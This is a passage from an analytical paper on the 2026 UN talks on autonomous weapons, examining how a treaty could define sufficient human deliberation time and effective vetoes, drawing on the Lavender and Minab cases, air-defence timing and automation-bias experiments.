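Pressure for negotiations had been growing both inside and outside the GGE. The UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are recommendations, arranged informal consultations in New York in 2025 through resolution 79/62. Later that year, 156 states voted for draft resolution L.41 in the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the draft called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 39 parties and three observer states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties.

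The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand led the campaign for a binding treaty and wanted states to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Supporting a treaty in principle commits a state to less than agreeing to negotiate on a particular text, so this figure does not show that 28 more states had accepted the September wording.

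Russia and the United States had both opposed new binding rules since at least March, when a Reuters report carried by ThePrint described their view that existing law suffices. Under the consensus rule, either country could block an agreement alone. The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, attributes the talks' failure to Russian objections that a final all-night session could not overcome, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States.

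The conference ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November with only a minimal consensus, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The new two-year mandate asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, which may carry no legal obligations. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the expert group will continue drafting until 2028, and the conference left it to the group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

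This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group could formulate only the elements of an instrument. Governments that want time to deliberate or a firm duty to suspend attacks can now propose them for the instrument itself. They will need the agreement of the states that resisted a mandatory list of measures in September.

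## How much time is sufficient for deliberation

Governments that propose a time requirement for the new instrument have no agreed wording to start from. ICRAC's condition requires enough time to deliberate but does not specify when the time starts or how much is enough. A drafter has to settle both points for situations as different as an incoming missile, which may leave a gun crew only seconds, and an airstrike on a house, where the attacker usually controls the timing.

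### What the clock measures

Suppose a loitering munition detects a vehicle. Its software takes 20 seconds to classify the vehicle and display it. The operator is busy with another munition and opens the picture 15 seconds later. The munition begins its dive 60 seconds after detection, and an abort command still works for 10 seconds after that. The operator has 25 seconds to look at the picture before the dive starts, but the army could report 70 seconds by counting from detection to the last possible abort.

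A rule that requires "sufficient time" without defining it permits either count. The shorter count fits the rule's purpose better, because nobody can deliberate about a target they have not seen. It is less obvious when the count should end. It ends at the dive if people must deliberate before they decide to use force, but if a veto is enough, it ends when an abort no longer works, which gives the operator 35 seconds. A drafter would also have to exclude time that the operator spends on other targets.

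An operator who has an hour to deliberate and approves a target after ten seconds arguably had sufficient time but used almost none of it. Only records of real operations can show whether operators used the time they had.

### A target, an attack or an operation

Suppose a commander and staff spend three hours planning a patrol by an armed drone, which then searches a valley for six hours and strikes 12 vehicles. Nobody considered any of the vehicles individually during the planning, because the drone had not yet found them, even though the planning time averages 15 minutes per vehicle. If the patrol counts as one attack, the three hours could still satisfy a rule that requires sufficient time "in every attack". If the rule applied to a whole operation, the army could count the same three hours towards hundreds of strikes.

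A rule that applied to each target would close this gap, but the drone would have to wait for a person 12 times. A compromise would let one period of deliberation cover several engagements if the people deliberating knew the facts that matter for each. Ten tanks in formation on an empty plain would meet that test, but 12 vehicles scattered among villages would meet it only if someone looked again before each strike.

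According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, proposed at the UN talks that people assess what the law requires "in specific operational circumstances" rather than in the abstract. Bangladesh also wanted more than a general legal assessment. Either proposal would make it hard to rely on one deliberation for a whole campaign, but neither specifies how many engagements a single assessment may cover.

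A rule for each target has the opposite weakness, because it requires nobody to consider the attacks as a whole. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary that accuses Israel of genocide, argues that examining attacks one at a time, as the law does, reveals almost nothing about the overall result once an army produces targets by the thousand. The point about drafting is sound whether or not one accepts the accusation. Each operator could deliberate properly about their own targets while no commander considered whether the whole operation should continue. A treaty could require both time for the operator to deliberate on each target and a periodic review of the operation by the commander.

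### How many seconds an air-defence crew has

In air defence, physics limits the time. Let D be the range at which the crew's radar detects an incoming missile, M the minimum range at which the defence can still stop it, v the missile's speed, and s the time the system needs for tracking, display and launching an interceptor. The time left for a human decision is then

t = (D − M)/v − s.

Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar at 25 kilometres. If the minimum intercept range is 2 kilometres, the missile takes about 77 seconds to cover the 23 kilometres before it is too close to intercept. If the system needs 30 of those seconds, the crew has about 47 to deliberate. If six missiles arrive together and one operator judges them in turn, each gets about 8 seconds, even assuming that the system can engage all six at once.

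The time shrinks quickly as missiles get faster, because the system time stays the same.

| Missile speed | Time to decide on one missile | Time for each of six |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 47 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 500 m/s | 16 seconds | Under 3 seconds |
| 700 m/s | 3 seconds | Half a second |
| 800 m/s | None | None |

Armies can give the crew some more time. A radar that detects the slowest of these missiles 10 kilometres farther out adds 33 seconds, and the crew gains every second that engineers cut from the system time. The operator could also make one decision about the whole salvo and use all 47 seconds for it. But a rule that required even one minute per missile would forbid the crew to defend itself against a single slow missile.

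Singapore used a hypothetical case of this kind to object to Ireland's proposal on 1 September. It said a human in that case was unlikely to have "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully". It added that the proposal seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy, and offered to work on alternative wording. The objection is stronger against a duty to deliberate, because weighing a target takes longer than pressing an abort button. It is strong for a salvo or a fast missile but weaker for a single slow missile, where 47 seconds may be enough to check for a friendly aircraft.

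### An exception for defence against objects

Norway replied that people need to be able to act on a judgement only when the law calls for one. On that view, the crew of an anti-missile gun can make many of its judgements before a missile arrives. When the crew switches the gun to automatic mode, it can consider whether crewed aircraft are nearby, where debris would fall, and whether the threat justifies automatic fire. It may have an hour to do so, and can do it again at each change of shift.

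A treaty could also explicitly exempt such systems, as Amoroso and Tamburrini suggested. No delegation proposed this in that afternoon's debate, but it would answer Singapore's objection without lowering the standard for other weapons.

A treaty exception for missile defence would rely on the gun's sensors to determine whether a particular target is really a missile. Patriot batteries, which are also defensive, shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq. The exception would therefore need conditions, such as airspace closed to crewed aircraft and a person who decides when automatic fire begins and ends. It should also cover only objects already flying towards the defended place, because otherwise an army could describe an attack on a distant launcher and its crew as missile defence.

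### Lavender and the 20-second review

When operators review a strike on a house in seconds, the reason is usually the number of targets and the pace their commanders want. Unlike a missile approaching at 300 metres per second, a house does not itself require a decision that fast.

The best-known allegation of such haste concerns Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that in the war's first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers knew that the system made what the army regarded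 as errors in about 10% of cases.

Checking a target's sex cannot reveal that the system has marked the wrong man. The alleged review was therefore inadequate in scope as well as length, because this check would miss most errors and spending longer on it would have achieved little. According to Abraham's sources, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or check why the system had chosen someone.

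The haste seems to have been avoidable. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, 30 officers could do it in the same time. Trained analysts may have been scarce, and some targets were hard to locate. But unlike a missile crew, whose time to decide is limited by physics, an army can reduce these constraints by adding staff or striking less often.

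The pressure for more targets reportedly came from the top of the Israeli government. According to an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites, the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Five weeks into the war, on 10 November 2023, the army put the number of targets it had struck at 15,000.

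The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes the description of Lavender. It told the Guardian that it does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and its procedures require an assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each one. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

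Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the opposing accounts and notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. It also cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say such tools are used only in a very preliminary part of the process. If they are right, the 20 seconds may have been one step in a longer review. However, the army did not say how long its independent examinations take, and officers under pressure may not have done what its directives require.

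*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than accuracy, but that nobody can fully assess the reported claims without access to the army's systems. This is a reason for a treaty to require records of when each reviewer opened a file, what the reviewer examined and when approval followed. Investigators could then check both the officers' account and the army's against those records.

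Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. According to both accounts, people authorised the strikes and separate weapons carried them out. Lavender is still relevant to the time requirement because it suggests how little human approval may involve when a machine supplies the targets.

### Targeting in the Iran war

American forces used decision support heavily in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Their main tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data to identify potential targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports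 that the White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to consider each one, because many can work in parallel and planners can prepare targets before a war starts. Figures on labour are more informative. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. Palantir's chief technology officer, quoted in a Rudaw opinion piece, said that targeting 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026. By his figures, and assuming 40-hour weeks, the work per target fell from between 52 and 104 hours to about five minutes.

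This is a vendor's claim. Much of the work in 2003 presumably went into collecting and sorting data, which software can now do without reducing anyone's deliberation. But if one person handles 1,000 targets in two weeks, that person can spend only about five minutes on each. Five minutes may be enough for an isolated radar, but hardly for a building in a town if the reviewer has to check who uses it.

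Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI tools could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop. By his account, these systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Reports differ on how much the systems proposed. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post's sources as saying that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

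Missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing the harm but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

Accounts of the Minab school strike differ in how much they blame AI. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", people had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the error to people. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian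 School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a September Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with outdated imagery and staff cuts. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described AI's role as unresolved.

The case matters for drafting whichever account is right. Semafor reports that newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Those reviewers would have needed time to obtain a new image and compare it with the old one, and someone with the authority to hold the strike until they had done so. Ten more minutes with the old image would not have helped. Sufficient time therefore has to include time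 to gather missing information as well as to think.

The opening hours of a war may justify faster targeting, because missile launchers move and surprise protects the attacker's forces, but this argument is much weaker for a building that will still be there the next day. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for military victory. Better software may also shorten the checks. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since Minab.

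### Four ways to write the requirement

A treaty could require "sufficient" time, set a fixed minimum time, cap the engagements per operator per hour, or list questions that someone must answer before the weapon applies force. The table shows how each rule would apply to the earlier examples, using an arbitrary minimum of one minute and an arbitrary cap of six engagements.

| Wording | Six missiles in 47 seconds | House reviewed in 20 seconds | Drone making 12 strikes in six hours |
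|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient" time | Army can argue that 8 seconds each was enough | Outcome depends on who judges | Three hours of planning might count |
| One minute per target | Forbids the defence | Adds 40 seconds | A person must consider every vehicle |
| Six engagements per operator per hour | Allows all six but not a seventh | Limits the hourly total, not the haste | Allows all 12 if spread out |
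| Questions answered first | Workable only if the crew answers in advance | Holds the strike until someone answers | Planners can answer only for a type of vehicle |

"Sufficient" is the easiest wording to agree on, and it can adapt to different weapons. But it is circular, because an army can define whatever time the operation left as sufficient. Drafters could reduce this problem by requiring armies to show in realistic trials, before they field a weapon, that its operators can complete a defined assessment in the time they will have. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether more time improves the operators' decisions.

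A fixed minimum time for deliberation, such as one minute, is easy to verify from a log, but the log cannot show whether the operator spent that time thinking. An operator could open ten target files at once, wait a minute and approve all ten. Commanders might also treat the minimum as the normal time, even for difficult targets. Different minimums for different weapons and targets would be fairer, perhaps none for missile defence and 30 minutes for an occupied building, but governments would have to negotiate each number and revise it as weapons changed.

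A cap on how many strikes each operator may approve per hour would require an army that wanted to attack faster to supply more operators. Rudaw cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day. At six per operator per hour, reviewing that many would take 833 hours of work, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. The limit on engagements that the GGE dropped in September 2026, by contrast, applied to each weapon and would not have protected an operator who supervised ten of them. But an army could evade a cap per operator by adding operators in name only or by counting a salvo as one engagement. Even an operator who followed the cap honestly could approve six strikes in two minutes and spend the rest of the hour idle.

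The list of questions comes closest to what the time is for. Before a strike, the responsible person might have to record:

- what evidence shows that the target is a military objective, and how old it is
- who else is likely to be there now
- what the attack is expected to gain
- what could change before impact, and who would notice.

The question about the age of the evidence would have mattered most at Minab. But software could fill in the answers, and tired operators could copy them from one file to the next. If the reports about ignored alerts are correct, a prompt that people can dismiss offers little protection. The system would have to block the strike until someone answered, which soldiers under fire would resist. A missile defence crew would need to answer once, before the attack, for a type of target and a closed area of sky.

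A sound rule would probably combine the list of questions with a requirement for "sufficient" time, defined as the time a trained person needs to answer them for that kind of target, including obtaining missing facts. It would exempt defences against incoming objects under strict conditions and treat reaching a cap on engagements as a warning that operators may be overloaded. This rule would be harder to negotiate than a single number, and inspectors would need access to records that armies normally keep secret.

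A rule confined to autonomous weapons would also be easy to avoid. An army could have an operator approve each target after a 20-second glance, then argue that its weapon was no longer covered because the text of September 2026 excludes systems whose users have determined the specific target. Stop Killer Robots treats the systems in Gaza and Iran as military AI more broadly, separate from the weapons it wants a treaty to regulate. Extending the time requirement to decision support would close the loophole, but it would also bring into the negotiations the targeting software that the United States and Israel already use in war.

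## Whether operators with time and a veto catch errors

Both proposed duties are based on the assumption that an operator with time to examine a target and a way to stop the attack will notice when something is wrong and act on it. Experiments support this assumption only in part. People sometimes accept a computer's error that they could have caught, but they also reject correct advice. Extra time seems to help little when an operator can see only what the computer shows.

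### The Tomahawk experiments behind ICRAC's ranking

Sharkey's objection to having operators merely approve a computer's choice rests mainly on an experiment by Mary Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cummings used an interface on which operators supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and decided how to allocate them, with recommendations from a computer. When the computer recommended the wrong option, operators who only had to approve its choice were significantly less accurate.

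Sharkey cites no comparable experiment to show that a timed veto is also unacceptable. The Tomahawk work is therefore evidence against having operators approve a single recommendation, but it does not show whether a veto is worse.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an earlier test in which 40 people monitored gauges while carrying out a tracking task. An automated aid gave them directions, and 39 of them followed incorrect directions even though they could have checked contrary evidence.

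It is less clear that haste makes this worse. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when they are short of time. Participants did use the automation significantly more often, but this does not mean they accepted its errors more often, and their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

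### Identifying aircraft with a computer's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested who follows such advice in a much larger experiment. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds, participants then saw advice attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

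Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. The predicted chance of changing an answer on the algorithm's advice was 20% for those who knew least about artificial intelligence, 25% for those who knew a little, and 16% for those who knew most. Participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and a better-hidden aircraft, so the difference cannot be attributed to time alone.

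The experiment is weak evidence about military operators for two reasons. It mainly measured how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. Participants also did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, getting an average of 2.65 of five aircraft right with no time limit, so they had good reason to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9%.

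Those percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, the predicted error rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Military education may explain the difference, but the researchers say they cannot prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the civilians. The model adjusts for practice scores, but perhaps not for every other difference between West Point cadets and civilians.

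The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, a failing known as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high, because the 516 rounds counted apparently include many in which the cadet already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four-ninths of rounds included an algorithm, so there would have been only about 524 easier rounds with an algorithm in total.

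The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. In the experiment, this description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but a cadet who trusts a manufacturer's description of a real system risks being misled in the same way.

### Unlimited time with nothing to check

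Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran an experiment that bears more directly on deliberation time, although they designed it to study trust in robots. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each for 0.65 seconds and with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted. The participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

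The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. The experimenters also reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

| | 135 participants in person | 423 participants online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

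Participants could study the image for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, so they could rely only on memory and the robot's advice. An operator who receives a target file with a conclusion but no underlying evidence is in a similar position. However, the participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting. The robot's advice was also random, and a working system's would be better. It is mildly reassuring that people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

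Advice can also sway judgements about how many civilian deaths are acceptable, which matters for proportionality. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then faced a hypothetical choice between sacrificing soldiers and civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer when the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of those 30, 28 changed it again when the assistant recommended protecting civilians.

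The human assistant was about as persuasive as the robot. With the human, 10 of 21 cadets changed their minds, compared with 20 of 41 with the robot. A second officer who has already endorsed the computer's recommendation may therefore add to its influence instead of checking it. But no group answered the question again without advice, so some of the cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

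### Soldiers who distrust the computer

*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026) found no automation bias among serving Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 participants. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was clearest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

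This is a serious challenge to the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It also seems to conflict with the reports of 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. But reluctance to approve strikes doesn't show that officers can recognise wrong ones. A suspicious officer might reject many lawful targets and still approve an unlawful one. An increase in approvals after a fuller explanation also doesn't show that the approvals were correct. Shereshevsky urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

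In 2024, Australian researchers tested whether 81 officer cadets made the right decision about when to shoot (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets watched video clips of about 20 seconds, playing the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, and could shoot a person who appeared or hold fire. Some clips carried labels imitating image-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, whether they were correct or not. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be inaccurate, and the cadets apparently relied on their own eyes.

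The cadets still made many mistakes. In one series of clips, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. If the researchers' model is an ordinary logit model, as its format suggests, its coefficients for the sharper footage imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29% when the person had a camera. On that reading, they usually shot the person with the camera. They did so even though they had a direct view, showed no sign of automation bias, and were completely free not to fire. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of the labels, but the error rate for the camera is far too high to be due to chance.

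### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

Operators had a veto over the Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003. Cummings, citing an American army report, writes that operators had ten seconds to overrule the computer's solution. Their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the operators lacked training in a complex system that acted unless someone objected. Horowitz and Kahn add that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles partly failed, and that the army's established practice favoured the automatic settings.

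Sharkey blames the ten-second limit on the veto. That is very little time, but another minute in front of an incorrect display might not have revealed that the aircraft was friendly. The operators also needed a separate source of information, such as flight plans or radio contact with air controllers, and enough training to doubt the display. Too many things went wrong at once to tell how much the short veto contributed.

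In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard, because they believed it was descending towards the ship when it was actually climbing. They had overridden or misread correct data. According to Cummings, investigators found nothing wrong with the hardware or software, but the display did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. Sailors had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the rate in their heads, on paper or with a calculator, during combat.

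Kahn and colleagues go further and write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress. On either account, the system held data that contradicted the crew's belief. Training the crew to be more sceptical of computers would not have helped, and might have made the error more likely. Adding the aircraft's rate of climb to the screen could have helped more.

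### What an effective veto needs

Independent information is probably the most important requirement. In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. An operator who can compare them with a separate, recent source might catch 80 of the errors, while one who sees only the software's summary might catch 10, and more time with the same summary would barely change that. Holbrook's experiment and the Patriot case both suggest a difference of this kind.

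Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the computer's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but that experiment did not test decisions about whether to kill. A treaty that required time to deliberate could require some of that time to come before the operator sees the recommendation.

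Better software can make operators less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the invented example, suppose engineers cut the number of wrong targets from 100 to 20, but the operator, now used to a reliable machine, catches only a quarter of them instead of 80%. The number of wrong strikes then falls only from 20 to 15, even though the software picks a fifth as many wrong targets.

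Operators may also miss errors because they have too much to do. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a pilot who supervises armed drones while flying a fighter. If a drone quickly supplied a list of targets in the middle of a fight, the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft on it. Cummings recommends lower levels of automation for changeable situations because the extra work keeps people engaged, but there must be a limit to this, since an overloaded operator is no better than an idle one.

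A good interface shows evidence that operators can check, including how old it is. Explanations of the software's reasoning made Israeli personnel less averse to its recommendations and, according to the abstract, more thoughtful about them. But research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs make people verify the output. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contribute to misplaced trust even among highly trained users such as pilots.

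Operators must also be free to refuse a strike. In flight simulations that Cummings describes, people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer automation-related errors and performed better overall. That supports asking operators to explain how they checked a target. But if commanders demand an explanation only when an operator refuses, approving a strike becomes easier than refusing it. Adding reviewers may not help, because people tend to feel less responsible when they share a task.

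None of these experiments put participants under a commander who wanted more targets and might punish delay, so they provide little evidence of how often operators would refuse an attack in a real campaign. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that incentives, political pressure and opaque software undermine human oversight of current systems, even though that oversight meets the formal requirement for a human in the loop. An army could test part of this argument by recording how often operators refuse and what happens to them afterwards.

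Even a free and attentive operator can veto only what appears on the screen. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when software highlights one building. The commander can veto the strike on that building, but the veto cannot reveal a safer target that the software ranked lower. The aircraft experiments did not test for such omissions, because participants could reconsider only after the adviser had given an opinion.

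### Whether speed and screens defeat human control

Some critics doubt that any of these improvements would be enough. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an ICRC blog post that does not represent the organisation's position, gives three reasons. The first is Sharkey's point about automatic reasoning. The second is that the software can process only what someone has turned into data, and its calculations may be unintelligible even to its engineers. The third is that armies want autonomous weapons largely for their speed, which leaves people less time to intervene.

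Other critics focus on the law. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will weaken as states start to treat probabilities as legal assessments. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) similarly argues that computational models may displace the judgement of particular contexts that proportionality requires.

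According to the blog post, training and experience might overcome automatic reasoning, but operators of artificial intelligence may be unable to form an accurate idea of how the system works, which they would need in order to notice when it fails. This is a good objection to relying on operators to find faults in the software's reasoning, but it is weaker where they can examine the target directly. An officer who sees a playground in a new satellite image can spot a possible error without knowing why the software classified the building as a barracks.

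Training cannot overcome the objection that missile defence leaves operators too little time to deliberate, but that objection is much weaker for attacks on buildings. The West Point results give some support to the view that training helps, but identifying aircraft in a survey for a little extra course credit is very different from combat.

### What a UN request to mitigate automation bias can do

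The UN drafts' call for measures against automation bias addresses only part of the problem. The American-led Political Declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 according to Kahn and colleagues, also asks states to train personnel to reduce the risk. If the non-binding text adopted in September 2026 keeps similar wording to the drafts, it gives governments a reason to ask one another about training, interfaces and test results. But the drafts' qualifier, "as much as possible", would let each army decide when it had done enough.

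The wording also covers only one kind of error, trusting the machine too much. An army could make its operators so suspicious of software that they ignored correct warnings, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done, and still claim to have mitigated automation bias. A more useful rule would require measuring how often operators decide correctly, both when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

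Armies could measure how often operators catch errors by planting false targets in realistic exercises, at a normal workload and without telling the operators which targets are false. If operators caught all of 20 planted errors, and each error was an independent test, the army could be 95% confident only that they would miss fewer than about one in seven. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. The exercises would also have to include lawful targets and correct warnings, because otherwise an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

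## Whether an attack can be suspended once it has begun

An operator who spots an error can prevent harm only if the weapon stops in time. That depends on how fast the weapon moves, whether an order can reach it, and what the order makes it do. Proposals for autonomous weapons use half a dozen verbs for stopping, often interchangeably, but a weapon may be capable of one of these actions and not another.

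### Six verbs for stopping

Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack, but it does not define either term. The table gives their ordinary meanings, using a loitering munition that targets radars as the example.

| Verb | What stops | Can it resume? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The attack, for good | Only after a new decision | The commander recalls the munition |
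| Suspend | The attack, for a time | Yes | The munition circles while the operator checks |
| Abort | An engagement or mission under way | Not without starting again | The munition breaks off its dive |
| Override | Whatever the software decided | Depends on the order | The operator rejects the radar it selected |
| Deactivate | The weapon | If the design allows | The operator disarms the warhead |
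| Self-destruct | The weapon, automatically | No | A timer detonates the warhead |

"Override" is a risky word for a treaty because it can also mean ordering a strike that the software advised against. A treaty that only requires operators to be able to override the software may therefore not ensure that they can stop an attack.

Deactivating a weapon is different from suspending an attack. If a crew switches off a launcher, a munition fired ten seconds earlier flies on. An operator can also suspend an attack without deactivating anything, by telling the munition to climb away and circle. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 measure refers only to switching off or destroying the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged governments to keep the ability to "deactivate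 or neutralize" the weapon, but did not ask them to add a power to suspend the attack. The ICRC relates the two more carefully, treating deactivation as a means of cancelling or suspending the attack.

Amended Protocol II, the CCW's 1996 rules on mines and booby traps, defines automatic mechanisms more firmly. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition. A self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable but leaves it intact. Self-deactivation also leaves it intact, and works by irreversibly using up a part the munition needs, such as its battery.

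For an operator, the most important difference may be whether the stop can be reversed. An operator who can stop an attack only by destroying an expensive munition will want to be sure first, while one who can suspend the attack can deliberate after suspending it. An operator supervising 20 munitions could pause them all with one command, then release each after checking its target.

### The distance within which nobody can stop the weapon

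A stop order has to pass through four steps. Someone must notice that circumstances have changed and decide to stop the attack, the message must arrive, and the weapon must reach a safe state. If these take n, d, m and s seconds, and the weapon approaches its target at v metres per second, it can no longer be stopped within a distance of

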